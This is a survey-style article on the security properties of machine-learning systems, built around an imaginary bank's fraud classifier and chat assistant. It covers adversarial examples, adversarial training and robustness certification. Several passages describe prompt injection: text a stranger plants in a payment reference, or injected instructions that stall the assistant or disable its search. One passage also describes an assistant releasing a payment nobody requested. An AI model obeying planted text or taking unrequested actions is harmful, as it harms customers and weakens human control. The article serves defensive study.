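# Security properties of machine-learning systems: robustness, confidentiality, integrity and controllability

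## What a security property is and how learned systems differ from ordinary software

A security property is a condition that a computer system must keep true even when someone tries to make it false. For example, a bank's system might have to ensure that outsiders cannot read customers' account balances and that only the bank's staff can change the interest rate. In machine learning, developers produce a program by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. Systems built this way have the security problems of ordinary software and several more that come from the fitting.

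Robustness is the degree to which a learned system keeps behaving correctly when someone alters its inputs, or when the inputs differ from the data it learned from. Confidentiality means keeping unauthorised people from obtaining the training data, the model or the data the model handles. Integrity means keeping the data, the model, its instructions and its resulting behaviour free of unauthorised influence. Controllability is the degree to which a human or other outside agent can direct, interrupt, correct or take over the system. Availability, which computer security traditionally groups with confidentiality and integrity, means that authorised users can reach the system when they need it.

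### Properties, threat models and mechanisms

An imaginary bank uses two learned components. A fraud classifier scores every card payment between 0 and 1, based on the amount, merchant, time and customer's recent history, and the bank holds any payment that scores above 0.9. A chat assistant, built on a language model, answers questions in the bank's app. It can look up a customer's transactions, freeze a card and release a held payment.

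Whether this bank is secure depends on what it wants to keep true. The textbook chapter *Security and Privacy* explains that security requirements differ from project to project, and that somebody has to decide which data is sensitive and who may access it. The bank might begin with these requirements: no customer can learn another customer's transactions, nobody outside the model team can alter the classifier, and text from a stranger cannot make the assistant release a payment.

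Nobody can test those sentences as they stand, because they don't specify an attacker. A threat model does, by stating what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), an early survey of attacks on machine learning, describes a system's security as always relative to the adversary's goals and capabilities. More formally, a system S has property P against a set of attackers A if P stays true whichever member of A attacks S. The bank's fraud screening may hold up against a thief with a stolen card number, but it may fail if A also includes a former employee who kept a copy of the classifier, even though the system is unchanged. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025), a specification from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, similarly describes a threat as consisting of an asset, an agent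 and a harmful action by that agent on that asset.

A protection mechanism is whatever the builders install to keep the property true, such as passwords, permission lists, encryption or digital signatures on files. People often confuse the mechanism with the property. Encrypting the balances is a mechanism, but whether they stay secret depends on who can get the key. Defending is harder than attacking because defenders must stop every attack in A, while an attacker needs only one that works. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) adopts the computer scientist Butler Lampson's view that no real system is perfectly secure, and that practical security means making attacks harder until the cost of protection balances the cost of recovery.

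### The classical triad

Most security requirements fall under confidentiality, integrity or availability, known as the CIA triad. The usual definitions come from the international standard ISO/IEC 27000. CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, prEN 18282 (*Artificial intelligence*), repeats them. Confidentiality holds when information does not reach unauthorised people, entities or processes. Integrity is the "property of accuracy and completeness". Availability is the property of being "accessible and usable on demand by an authorized entity".

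Confidentiality, integrity and availability are easy to apply to the bank's ordinary software. Confidentiality fails if one customer sees another's transactions, integrity fails if somebody forges a balance, and availability fails if junk traffic keeps the payment service from answering. With a learned system, the training records, the model, the prompts and the logs of use also need protection, which adds assets under all three properties. The bank has a reason to keep even the classifier's inner workings private, since a fraudster who knew them could shape payments to score just under the threshold.

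ETSI counts the ability to reverse an attack's effects as a key aspect of integrity, and this is harder with a learned model than with ordinary software. A bank that finds a forged balance can restore the entry from a backup, but once a model has learned from forged training records, undoing their effects takes significant retraining with large amounts of reliable data.

### The parts of a learned system

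Training begins with a function h(x; w). Here x is the description of a payment and w stands for the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The engineers choose the form of the function and leave the weights open. They also have n past payments with labels y (fraud or not) and a loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is. A training algorithm then looks for weights that make the average loss small:

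average loss = (1/n) × [loss(h(x₁; w), y₁) + … + loss(h(xₙ; w), yₙ)]

The bank then deploys the model, which computes h(x; w) for new payments. Engineers call this phase inference. Many systems also retrain regularly on data from their own use.

The assistant runs on a language model, which takes in text and generates a continuation one token, or small piece of text, at a time. The bank steers the model with a system prompt, a standing set of instructions placed before the customer's message. The software may also add retrieved documents or account records to the input. If the bank lets the model's output trigger tools, such as one that freezes a card, and feeds the results into the next prompt, the system is an agent.

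What an attacker can do depends on which parts of the system they can reach. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes control over the training data (with or without its labels), the model's parameters, the source code and the run-time inputs, as well as query access. For generative systems it adds control over resources, meaning documents or web pages that the system will take in while running. A merchant who writes a sentence into the reference field of a card payment has this kind of control, because the assistant will process the sentence when the customer asks what the payment was.

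An attacker's knowledge of a system is separate from their access to it. In NIST's usage, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and may only be able to send inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between; they might know the architecture but not the weights. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues used a broader definition of white-box that included attackers with some information about the model or its training data. Readers who compare results across papers need to check which definition each paper uses.

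Researchers test systems against white-box attackers mainly to learn how they fare in the worst case, even where such attackers may seem unlikely, as with a classifier that a bank keeps on its own servers. In a 2018 talk, Papernot added a practical reason, that secrecy about a model tends not to last. An insider can leak the model, or someone can take apart a device that contains it. An attacker with only query access can train a substitute on the model's answers and develop attacks against it, and inputs that fool the substitute often fool the original.

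### Where the old definitions strain

A programmer can specify what a transfer function must do (subtract the sum from one account, add it to the other, refuse if the balance is too low), and a tester can check any output against that specification. Nobody can write such a specification for the fraud classifier. If the bank could state exactly which payments are fraudulent, it would program that rule instead of training a model. It has only labelled examples, and the boundary the model learns from them between fraudulent and honest payments only approximates the real one. *Security and Privacy* attributes most attacks specific to machine learning to the practice of fitting models to data without clear specifications.

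Because a learned system has no full specification, its integrity is particularly hard to assess. If integrity means accuracy, the output has to be checked against something. A stored balance can be checked against a ledger, but there is nothing to compare a fraud score of 0.62 with, except perhaps a customer's complaint some weeks later.

Errors also turn up with nobody attacking. Learning theory promises something about a trained model, but less than one might hope. In the standard account, called "probably approximately correct" or PAC learning, which Papernot and colleagues use, the guarantee reads:

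P( |r(h\*) − r(ĥ)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here r is the expected loss over the distribution D from which the data comes, h\* is the best function in the family under consideration, and ĥ is the one that training finds. With enough samples and a good search, the trained model comes within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee concerns average loss, so the model can be badly wrong in regions where payments rarely fall, with little effect on its measured accuracy. Even a model with 100% accuracy could misclassify inputs that have zero probability under D. If the bank's classifier gets 99.9% of a million daily payments right, it makes a thousand mistakes a day even without an attacker, and the bank may well accept them. But an attacker, instead of drawing payments at random, looks for one of those mistakes and repeats it.

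The guarantee also assumes that payments after deployment come from the same distribution as those used in training. Papernot and colleagues describe most attacks as someone changing this distribution, during training or afterwards. Even without an attacker, a model has no way to reject an input it was never built to handle. Their example is an insurer's model that classifies people as having a high risk of cancer, a high risk of diabetes, or a low risk. The model must choose one of these three labels even for a patient whose only condition is nearsightedness. They also observe that people expect correct predictions on inputs whose integrity nobody has verified.

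In ordinary software, the bank guards its code and what customers type stays input, but in a learned system, input can change the system's behavior as code would. Each time a customer taps "this payment was mine", the bank may add a label to next month's training set. A gang with enough accounts could use these labels to train the classifier to trust a merchant the gang owns, without breaking in or exceeding its permissions. The assistant has a faster version of the same problem. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. They compare this to the flaw behind SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form.

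Confidentiality is also harder to protect, because even if the bank restricts access to its training records, the model's answers may reveal information about them to anyone who asks enough questions.

Cryptographers can prove that some of their schemes are secure under stated conditions. According to Vassilev and colleagues, no comparable proofs exist for widely used learning algorithms, so the evidence for most defences comes from tests, and a new attack may defeat them. Differential privacy is an exception for training data because it sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the results of a computation.

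The old vocabulary is still useful. Papernot went through Saltzer and Schroeder's ten classic design principles for computer protection and asked what each would mean for machine learning. "Fail-safe defaults", for instance, might mean withholding any prediction made with low confidence, so that the bank sends doubtful payments to a person. An attacker can respond by aiming for confident mistakes, so the measure makes an attack harder without ruling it out. *Security and Privacy* goes further and recommends treating the model as an unreliable component, because many security properties cannot hold for the model alone. That seems right, since the classical definitions mostly still work for the whole bank, including its permission checks and staff, and are hardest to apply to the classifier by itself.

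### How the main sources divide the ground

Standards and surveys group the properties differently. Papernot and colleagues add privacy to the triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and observe that the four form two pairs. Attacks on confidentiality and privacy are attempts to extract information about the model or its data. Attacks on integrity and availability target the model's outputs, often with the same methods.

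For predictive systems such as the fraud classifier, Vassilev and colleagues list availability, integrity and privacy. They include theft of the model's weights under privacy, following what they say is the field's habit, though it would fall under confidentiality in an older taxonomy. For generative systems they add misuse enablement, in which someone gets round the owner's restrictions on the system. If a customer talks the bank's assistant into drafting scam emails, no secret has leaked and the service is running fine, so the failure has no obvious place in the triad. Robustness is the ability to withstand all of these attacks, rather than a separate category in this scheme.

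European law classifies these properties differently. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems, treating robustness as separate from security. CEN-CENELEC wrote prEN 18282 to support Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, and sent the draft to its members for enquiry in May 2026, so the details may still change. The draft defines incidents in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability, but groups its measures by type of attack: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. For each type, it sets out ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the threat. It leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, does not replace the Act's requirements on human oversight, and does not guarantee protection against every attack.

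Work from 2026 tends to keep the triad and add to it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) adds five objectives, including "agency control", which requires that a model not exceed the user's intent, its tool privileges or the organisation's policy. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) divides integrity into several kinds, such as the integrity of an agent's goal and of its stored state, and adds oversight and accountability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) divides integrity into model, output, provenance and "semantic" integrity, the last meaning that behaviour stays as intended across languages and over time.

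| Source | Top-level division | Place of robustness | Place of human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | Triad plus privacy | A goal of defences | No category of its own |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Availability, integrity, privacy; misuse for generative systems | Ability to withstand all the attacks | No category of its own |
| CEN-CENELEC, for Article 15(5) | Five groups of attacks and flaws | Beside cybersecurity in Article 15 | Separate requirement of the Act |
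| Hashemi Natanzi and Tang | Triad plus five objectives | Part of the defences | "Agency control" |

The same event can have different names in different lists. Suppose a fraudster adjusts the amount and timing of a payment until the classifier lets it pass. Papernot and NIST call this an integrity violation, the European draft calls it "model evasion", and much of the research literature calls it a failure of robustness. A supplier's claim that its product "preserves integrity" therefore means little unless the reader knows which list the supplier used.

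Controllability is a newer concern than the triad, and it is hard to tell when someone first grouped it with them. *Cyber Security Requirements for Platforms Enhancing AI Reproducibility* (2023) reproduces a list of 26 information-security properties that includes "intervenability" but not controllability. The international specification ISO/IEC TS 8200 treats controllability as a subject of its own, and *Position* (2026), which argues that AI safety requires effective controllability, calls for timely interruption and for control that persists under prompt injection, among other things. Controllability fits the definition of a security property as well as secrecy does, to the extent that an attacker might well want to make a condition like "the bank's staff can stop the assistant at any moment" false. A fair objection to calling it a security property is that people can also lose control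 of a system without an attacker.

### Availability

NIST's taxonomy describes availability as timely and reliable access to a system's services. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) separates availability during training from availability at inference. The bank's customers notice only whether the running system answers in time. A crude attack is to flood the system with requests. If the card network needs an answer within half a second, the bank must decide beforehand what happens when the classifier gives none. Letting unscored payments through would allow fraud during a flood, while blocking them would stop honest customers from paying.

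Learned systems are also open to energy-latency attacks, in which someone sends inputs that take an unusual amount of computation to process, increasing power use and delay. The attacker needs only black-box access, and Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have developed such attacks for neural networks across many vision and language tasks. The assistant, for example, generates its answer token by token, so a request that produces an enormous answer takes far more computation than a question about opening hours. A limit on requests per minute does little against an attacker who sends only a few such requests. If the bank pays a supplier by the token, the damage may be a larger bill, which Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list as "denial-of-wallet".

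A third party can do something similar with planted text. Vassilev and colleagues describe injected instructions that make the model complete a long task before answering, and others that forbid it to use its search function, which leaves the service running but of little use.

Papernot and colleagues call availability "ill defined for a model in isolation". The bank's model by itself is a function that has a value h(x; w) for every payment x, so it cannot be unavailable. Availability becomes meaningful only when the bank runs the model on particular machines, with a queue, a time limit and a fallback, because only then can an answer be late. Energy-latency attacks exploit the fact that the work an input demands depends on the model, but the harm they do also depends on the deployment. An input that stalls one deployment does little harm in another with a hard cap on computation per request.

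The dependence also runs the other way. In Papernot's example, a network controller relies on a learned intrusion detector, and if an attacker can corrupt the detector's judgement, the whole network may become unavailable. Likewise, an attacker who gets the bank's classifier to flag every payment has shut down the card service, even though every server is still running. Such cases blur the line between integrity and availability. ETSI counts degraded performance as a loss of availability once it is significant enough, but gives no numerical threshold. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) notes that the prevalent attacks on availability work by violating the integrity of a system's output on a large scale. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that generative systems under load may switch to a smaller model or drop retrieval instead of failing, so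 that an availability incident looks like a quality incident. A bank that monitors only uptime would not detect such an incident.

### Security and safety

Security is defined in terms of an adversary, whereas safety concerns harm from any cause. Some works divide the two more sharply. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) assigns unintentional harm to safety and intentional harm to security. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, separates functional safety, which covers accidental injury or damage from a malfunction, from IT security, which protects the application against its environment. This sharper division helps in assigning responsibilities, but it sorts harms by cause, which may be unknown at first. A customer whose card is blocked abroad is in the same position whether a fraud classifier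 wrongly flagged an unusual trip or someone corrupted its training data.

Many cases are clearly either safety problems or security problems. A classifier that wrongly blocks people who have just moved house is a safety problem if financial harm counts, even though no attacker is involved. A competitor who copies the classifier has breached security but may have harmed only the bank. A fraudster who gets the assistant to release a held payment from a pensioner's account causes both a security failure and a safety failure.

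Safety and security differ more in how they are tested than in the harms they concern. A safety engineer tests how often a failure will happen in expected use, where one in a million may be acceptable, while a security engineer tests whether anyone can cause it deliberately. A failure that affects one ordinary payment in a million can happen every time for someone who has found the input that causes it. Good average performance is therefore weak evidence of security, though robustness against attack can be useful evidence of safety. Vassilev and colleagues describe the study of attacks as neither a complete solution to safety nor a subset of it.

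The same remedy often prevents both accidents and attacks. Suppose an assistant releases a held payment that nobody asked it to release. On a strict reading, no security property has failed, because nobody attacked the system. But requiring the customer to confirm every release on their own phone would have prevented this error, and it would also prevent a release triggered by text that a stranger had planted.

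## Robustness of classifiers to altered inputs

A classifier's inputs can change by chance or because an attacker alters them, and robustness to each kind of change needs its own measure.

### Natural change

Natural distribution shift is an unplanned difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. For example, fog may obscure a camera's view, or a hospital may start treating patients from another region. A bank may gain a new group of customers, such as students who have moved abroad, whose payment patterns are rare in the training data.

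The usual measure is accuracy on labelled examples of the new kind. If D is the distribution behind the training data and D′ the one behind the new data, then:

drop under shift = accuracy on D − accuracy on D′

Suppose the fraud classifier gets 99.9% of ordinary payments right and 99.2% of the students' payments. Accuracy drops by only 0.7 percentage points, but the error rate is eight times as high for the students. The figure also covers only this one D′. Testers therefore often try a collection of shifts, such as blur, sensor noise and snow for images, and report the average or the worst result. The collection may still not include the shift that occurs next year.

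### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea to theoretical work in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013, two research groups independently found an efficient way to make such inputs for neural networks. The attacker keeps the model's weights fixed, computes how the loss changes with the input, and adjusts the input to increase the loss, whereas training adjusts the weights to reduce it.

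Simple arithmetic helps explain why tiny changes to an image can change a classifier's output. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a model multiplies each number by a weight of average size 0.01 and adds the results. An attacker who shifts every number up or down by 0.03, depending on the sign of its weight, moves the total by about 0.9 without visibly changing any single pixel. Real networks are more complicated than this sum. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that image models rely on features that help predict the label but do not match what people perceive.

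The attacks also work in the physical world. Researchers have misled face recognition with printed eyeglass frames and a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers. An attacker does not need the model's weights, since recent methods that only query the model typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

In practice, attackers may use simple tricks instead of this mathematics. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made using techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring.

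### Adversarial risk and distance

To measure robustness against an attacker, testers have to state how much the attacker may change. They usually choose a distance ε and allow any altered input x′ within ε of the original x. (This ε has nothing to do with the error margin in the PAC guarantee.) The adversarial risk is then the expected worst-case loss:

r_ε(h) = E[ max loss(h(x′; w), y) ], where the maximum runs over all x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε

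The expectation E averages over inputs from D, as in ordinary risk, but for each input the attacker picks the alteration within ε that causes the greatest loss. When ε = 0, the formula gives ordinary risk. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then 1 − r_ε(h) is the model's true robust accuracy, the share of inputs that it classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within ε.

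The double bars stand for a way of measuring distance, and researchers mostly use one of these:

- L0 counts how many numbers in the input have changed.
- L1 adds up the sizes of the changes.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, √(Σ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²).
- L∞ is the largest change to any single number, max |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|.

If an attacker changes one number in an input by 0.03 and another by 0.04, the L0 distance is 2, the L1 distance is 0.07, the L2 distance is 0.05 and the L∞ distance is 0.04. An L∞ limit lets the attacker change every pixel a little, whereas an L0 limit allows large changes to a few pixels. The common L∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker shift each colour value of every pixel by up to eight steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

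The definition assumes that the correct label y stays the same everywhere within ε. That is plausible for an image whose pixel values have changed by eight steps. For payments, a small distance is hard to define because the amount, the merchant and the hour have no common unit. Vassilev and colleagues report that attacks designed for images produce impossible inputs when applied unchanged to network traffic and similar data. The bank would do better to list what a thief can vary (for example, the amount and the timing, but not the customer's history) and take the maximum over those changes.

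### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence puts the attack inside the training loop. Instead of the average loss, adversarial training minimises the average worst-case loss:

min over w of (1/n) × Σ [ max loss(h(x′; w), yᵢ) ], where each maximum runs over all x′ with ‖xᵢ − x′‖ ≤ ε

This is a min-max problem. The inner maximum belongs to the attacker and the outer minimum to the defender. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). For an L∞ limit, the procedure for each batch of training images goes like this:

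1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute how the loss changes with each pixel, and move every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the loss.
3. If any pixel has moved by more than ε, pull it back to the limit.
4. Repeat the second and third steps several times, then update the weights on the altered images with their correct labels.

With ten attack steps, each update takes roughly eleven times the computation of ordinary training. A model trained only against a weak attack may learn to resist that attack but remain vulnerable to a stronger one. PGD finds a bad x′ but not necessarily the worst one, so a low training loss does not prove that the true adversarial risk is low.

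### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Tests can make a defence look more robust than it is. Vassilev and colleagues describe a series of published defences that their inventors tested against weak attacks and that others then broke. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. A frequent cause of misleading test results is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. The model then looks robust because gradient attacks fail, but other kinds of attack can still succeed.

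AutoAttack (Croce and Hein, 2020) makes this kind of mistake less likely. It runs a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the tester to choose. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, ignores gradients and searches at random using only the model's outputs. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey that also introduces a testing tool, reports that Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy than originally claimed in all but one case, often by more than 10 points.

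RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. For each model, it records clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered test images) and robust accuracy under a fixed distance limit. Its best-known track uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with an L∞ limit of 8/255.

A fixed test makes results comparable but has limits. Talluri reports that a later method, the Margin Decomposition attack, beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. The survey also describes a benchmark of 16 models under nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack for each model, accuracy fell below random guessing. A high rank on an L∞ leaderboard is therefore weak evidence of robustness to other changes, such as rotation.

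### The accuracy cost of robustness

RobustBench lists only defended models, so readers cannot see how accurate an ordinary model would have been. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds this comparison for all 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench tracks. It subtracts the clean accuracy of an ordinary, or "vanilla", model from that of the robust model.

| Track | Models | Mean clean / robust accuracy | Most robust model, clean / robust | Best ordinary model | Mean loss against a matched architecture |
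|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% / 53.44% | 93.6% / 75.28% | 99.50% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% / 76.36% | 95.51% / 87.28% | 99.50% | 3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% / 32.12% | 75.13% / 44.78% | 96.08% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% / 46.69% | 78.80% / 62.12% | 91.00% | 8.52 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the L∞ limit misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered images, about thirteen times as many as the best ordinary model, which misclassifies 0.5%. Under attack, the robust model gets nearly a quarter wrong. Whether it is the better choice depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm each error does. If attacks affected one payment in ten thousand, a bank might well lose more from the extra errors on honest customers than it saved by resisting attacks.

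Comparing robust models with the best ordinary model exaggerates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because that model may also have a better design. Bunzel therefore matches each robust model to an ordinary one with the same architecture, or with a related architecture if no figure for the same one has been published. The losses are smaller but remain, and the robust model is more accurate in only two comparisons, by 0.40 and 0.39 points. About half of the matches are to related architectures. Using only exact matches reduces the mean loss on CIFAR-100 from 17.47 to 13.96 points and changes it little on the other tracks.

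These figures come from the paper's tables. Some of its chart captions contradict them, including one that puts every robust CIFAR-10 model at or below 64% clean accuracy. The ordinary models' accuracies come from different papers and collections, with different training recipes, so a difference of a point or two means little. The newest robust model in the set dates from 2024.

It is less clear whether the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Vassilev and colleagues call the trade-off inherent. Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis supporting this view, but also work claiming that robustness and accuracy can be reconciled. The mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024, so at least part of the early loss came from poor methods. On CIFAR-10 under the L∞ limit, the robust system that comes closest to the best ordinary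 model's clean accuracy trails it by 4.27 points and combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one.

### Certification by randomized smoothing

Attacks can show that a model fails, but they cannot prove that it is robust. A certificate proves that, for a particular input, no alteration within a stated radius changes the model's prediction. Randomized smoothing is the certification method that scales best to large networks. It treats the network as a black box, adds random noise to many copies of the input, and returns the most common prediction. Early versions of the proof used ideas from differential privacy, but the usual version now relies on the geometry of the normal distribution.

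Take a base classifier f, an input x and a noise level σ. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, set out the standard procedure, which runs as follows:

1. Make many copies of x and add fresh normally distributed noise, with standard deviation σ, to every number in each copy.
2. Let f classify all the copies. The class with the most votes is the prediction of the smoothed classifier.
3. Estimate p, the probability that f gives this class to a noisy copy. As the vote is only a sample, use a lower confidence bound on p.
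4. If the bound is above 1/2, certify the radius R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise decline to certify.

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. Changing x by an L2 distance of up to 0.64 therefore cannot alter the smoothed classifier's prediction.

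The formula follows from how much the noisy copies of the original and altered inputs overlap. If an attacker moves x by a distance s, the cloud of noisy copies also moves by s, but most of it still overlaps the original cloud. In the worst case, the winning class's share of the votes falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ). In the example, a move of 0.64 gives Φ(1.28 − 1.28) = Φ(0) = 0.5, the point at which the class could lose its majority. The argument does not depend on the internals of f, so it holds for any network.

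With more than two classes, the runner-up may get far fewer than all the remaining votes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) gives the more general form R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A is the winner's share of the votes and p_B is the runner-up's. If the runner-up has 2% of the votes in the example, the radius grows from 0.64 to about 0.83.

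The number of copies matters because of the confidence bound. If 900 of 1,000 copies vote for the winner, the bound at 99.9% confidence is only about 0.87, and the radius falls to about 0.56. If 90,000 of 100,000 do, the radius is about 0.63. Park and colleagues cite a certification time of roughly 110 seconds per image for 100,000 copies on one graphics processor, while the target response time for the bank's card network is half a second.

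A larger σ gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also obscures detail that f needs. Lin and colleagues show that certified accuracy drops sharply if f was not trained on noisy images, while training on noise takes more computation and can lower clean accuracy. Smoothing is therefore less useful as an addition to already trained models than the theorem suggests.

Several groups are trying to cut the number of runs. Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the outcome of the vote in a single run, and report certified accuracy within 0.84 points of the full procedure. Their proof assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as a set of calibration images, which may not hold for an attacker's inputs. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) accounts for the attacker during calibration, but guarantees only that the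 average rate of wrongly approved inputs stays below a chosen level, such as 5%. That might be enough for auditing a large dataset, but it offers less protection when an attacker can concentrate on kinds of input with above-average error rates.

### Lipschitz-based certificates

A different approach builds the limit into the network. A function has Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. Suppose a classifier computes a score f(x) and answers "fraud" when the score is positive and "honest" when it is negative. To change the answer, an attacker has to bring the score to zero, which requires a move of at least:

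R = |f(x)| / K

A score of 1.2 with K = 2 gives a radius of 0.6. The calculation takes one run of the network and no sampling, and the result is certain.

It is hard to find a K small enough to be useful. Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a bound for the whole network, but twenty layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a K of more than 3,000, which leaves almost no certified radius. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps K at 1 by using layers that never stretch distances, mainly rotations and reflections of the data and shifts of the image features. Earlier networks of this kind were mostly small, but LipNeXt reaches two billion parameters and keeps improving with size.

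On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the largest LipNeXt model has 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 36/255. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model both classifies correctly and certifies at that radius. Zargarbashi and colleagues report 56.08% for randomized smoothing at the same radius, with a much smaller network but 2,000 runs per image. Smoothing certifies more images but needs far more computation for each. Hu and colleagues object that it can also certify an input whose classification is not stable, typically in fewer than 0.1% of cases, and they consider even this rate too high for security-critical uses. That seems too strict for the bank, which already accepts a larger error rate in the classifier itself.

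### Stable, correct and unattacked

A robustness certificate gives a distance within which a classifier's predicted class stays the same. If the prediction is right, an attacker has to change the input by at least that distance to make it wrong. An adversarial example can also have a certificate, and the nearest change of class may then lead back to the right answer. In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that the word "certified" gives the wrong and possibly dangerous impression that somebody has checked the answer. Their first theorem states that the existence of a certificate does not by itself show whether anyone has attacked the input.

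Randomized smoothing can certify the answers of a classifier that ignores its input. If a bank's fraud-detection model answers "honest" with probability 0.75 for every payment, smoothing with σ = 0.5 would certify each of these answers at a radius of about 0.34, including the wrong answers for all the frauds.

Zargarbashi and colleagues write that a certificate at a large enough radius signals that "the prediction can be trusted" with respect to the threat model. This reasoning holds for attacks within the certified radius. Suppose an attacker moves x to x′, at most r away, and the bank receives x′ and certifies it at radius r. Then x lies within the certified region around x′, so the model would have given x the same answer. The bank therefore knows that no attack of that size changed the answer, though it does not know whether an attack took place.

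Cullen and colleagues accept this for an attacker who stays within the certified distance. The remaining dispute is over how much that condition leaves out, and their argument is the stronger one. An attacker who moves further than r can land deep in the region that the model classifies as honest and receive a certificate there. The bank cannot check the distance because it never sees the original payment, and a payment that a thief invents from scratch may have no original.

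Certification also does not guarantee that a prediction is correct. In the certification researchers' own ImageNet test at radius 0.14, smoothing certified 70.06% of the images, but only 56.08% were both certified and correctly classified. About one in five certified images was therefore misclassified, even without an attack. At radius 0.75 the proportion was about one in ten, which suggests that predictions certified at a larger radius are more often correct, though no theorem guarantees this. Benchmarks count only correct predictions towards certified accuracy, but a deployed system cannot exclude the wrong ones because it does not have the correct labels.

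Certificates are also limited by the distance they use. A certificate for L2 changes guarantees much less against L∞ changes, because small shifts to many pixel values can add up to a large L2 distance. For an image of 3,072 numbers, Cullen and colleagues' conversion divides the radius by √3,072, or about 55. The radius of 0.64 from the worked example therefore covers L∞ changes of only about three brightness steps, while the standard test allows eight. Rotating an image may also take it outside the certified region. An attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search, so the paper recommends showing them only to people with trusted access to the model.

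Cullen and colleagues also respond to the argument that a partial guarantee is better than none. They say the language of guarantees may lead users to neglect other protection, and they warn of "security theater". They support this claim about how users will behave by analogy with privacy technology, not with a study of people who use certificates. The mathematical limits of certificates hold whether or not users behave this way. A certificate excludes one kind of interference with one prediction, and a bank could reasonably use it for that alongside its other checks.

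### Upper and lower limits

Attacks and certificates approach the same unknown number from opposite sides. For one model, one distance limit and one set of test inputs:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The right-hand side holds because an attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists. A better attack may find one, so an attack-based score can only fall as testing improves. The left-hand side holds because certificates are sound but incomplete. Every certified prediction is stable, but a stable prediction may lack a certificate if the proof was not strong enough.

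Suppose a bank tests its classifier on 1,000 payments and it gets 950 right. An attack flips 200 of the correct answers, leaving 750, so robust accuracy on this test set is at most 75%. A certification method proves that 600 of the correct answers are stable, so robust accuracy is at least 60%. The other 150 payments are undecided because the attack failed on them and the method could not prove them stable. A stronger attack or a tighter proof could narrow the range between the two bounds.

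With randomized smoothing, the lower limit holds only at the stated confidence level and only for the smoothed classifier, so the bank would have to deploy and attack that version. Software that computes certificates can also have bugs. Talluri cites a project called SoundnessBench that found errors in three established verification programs.

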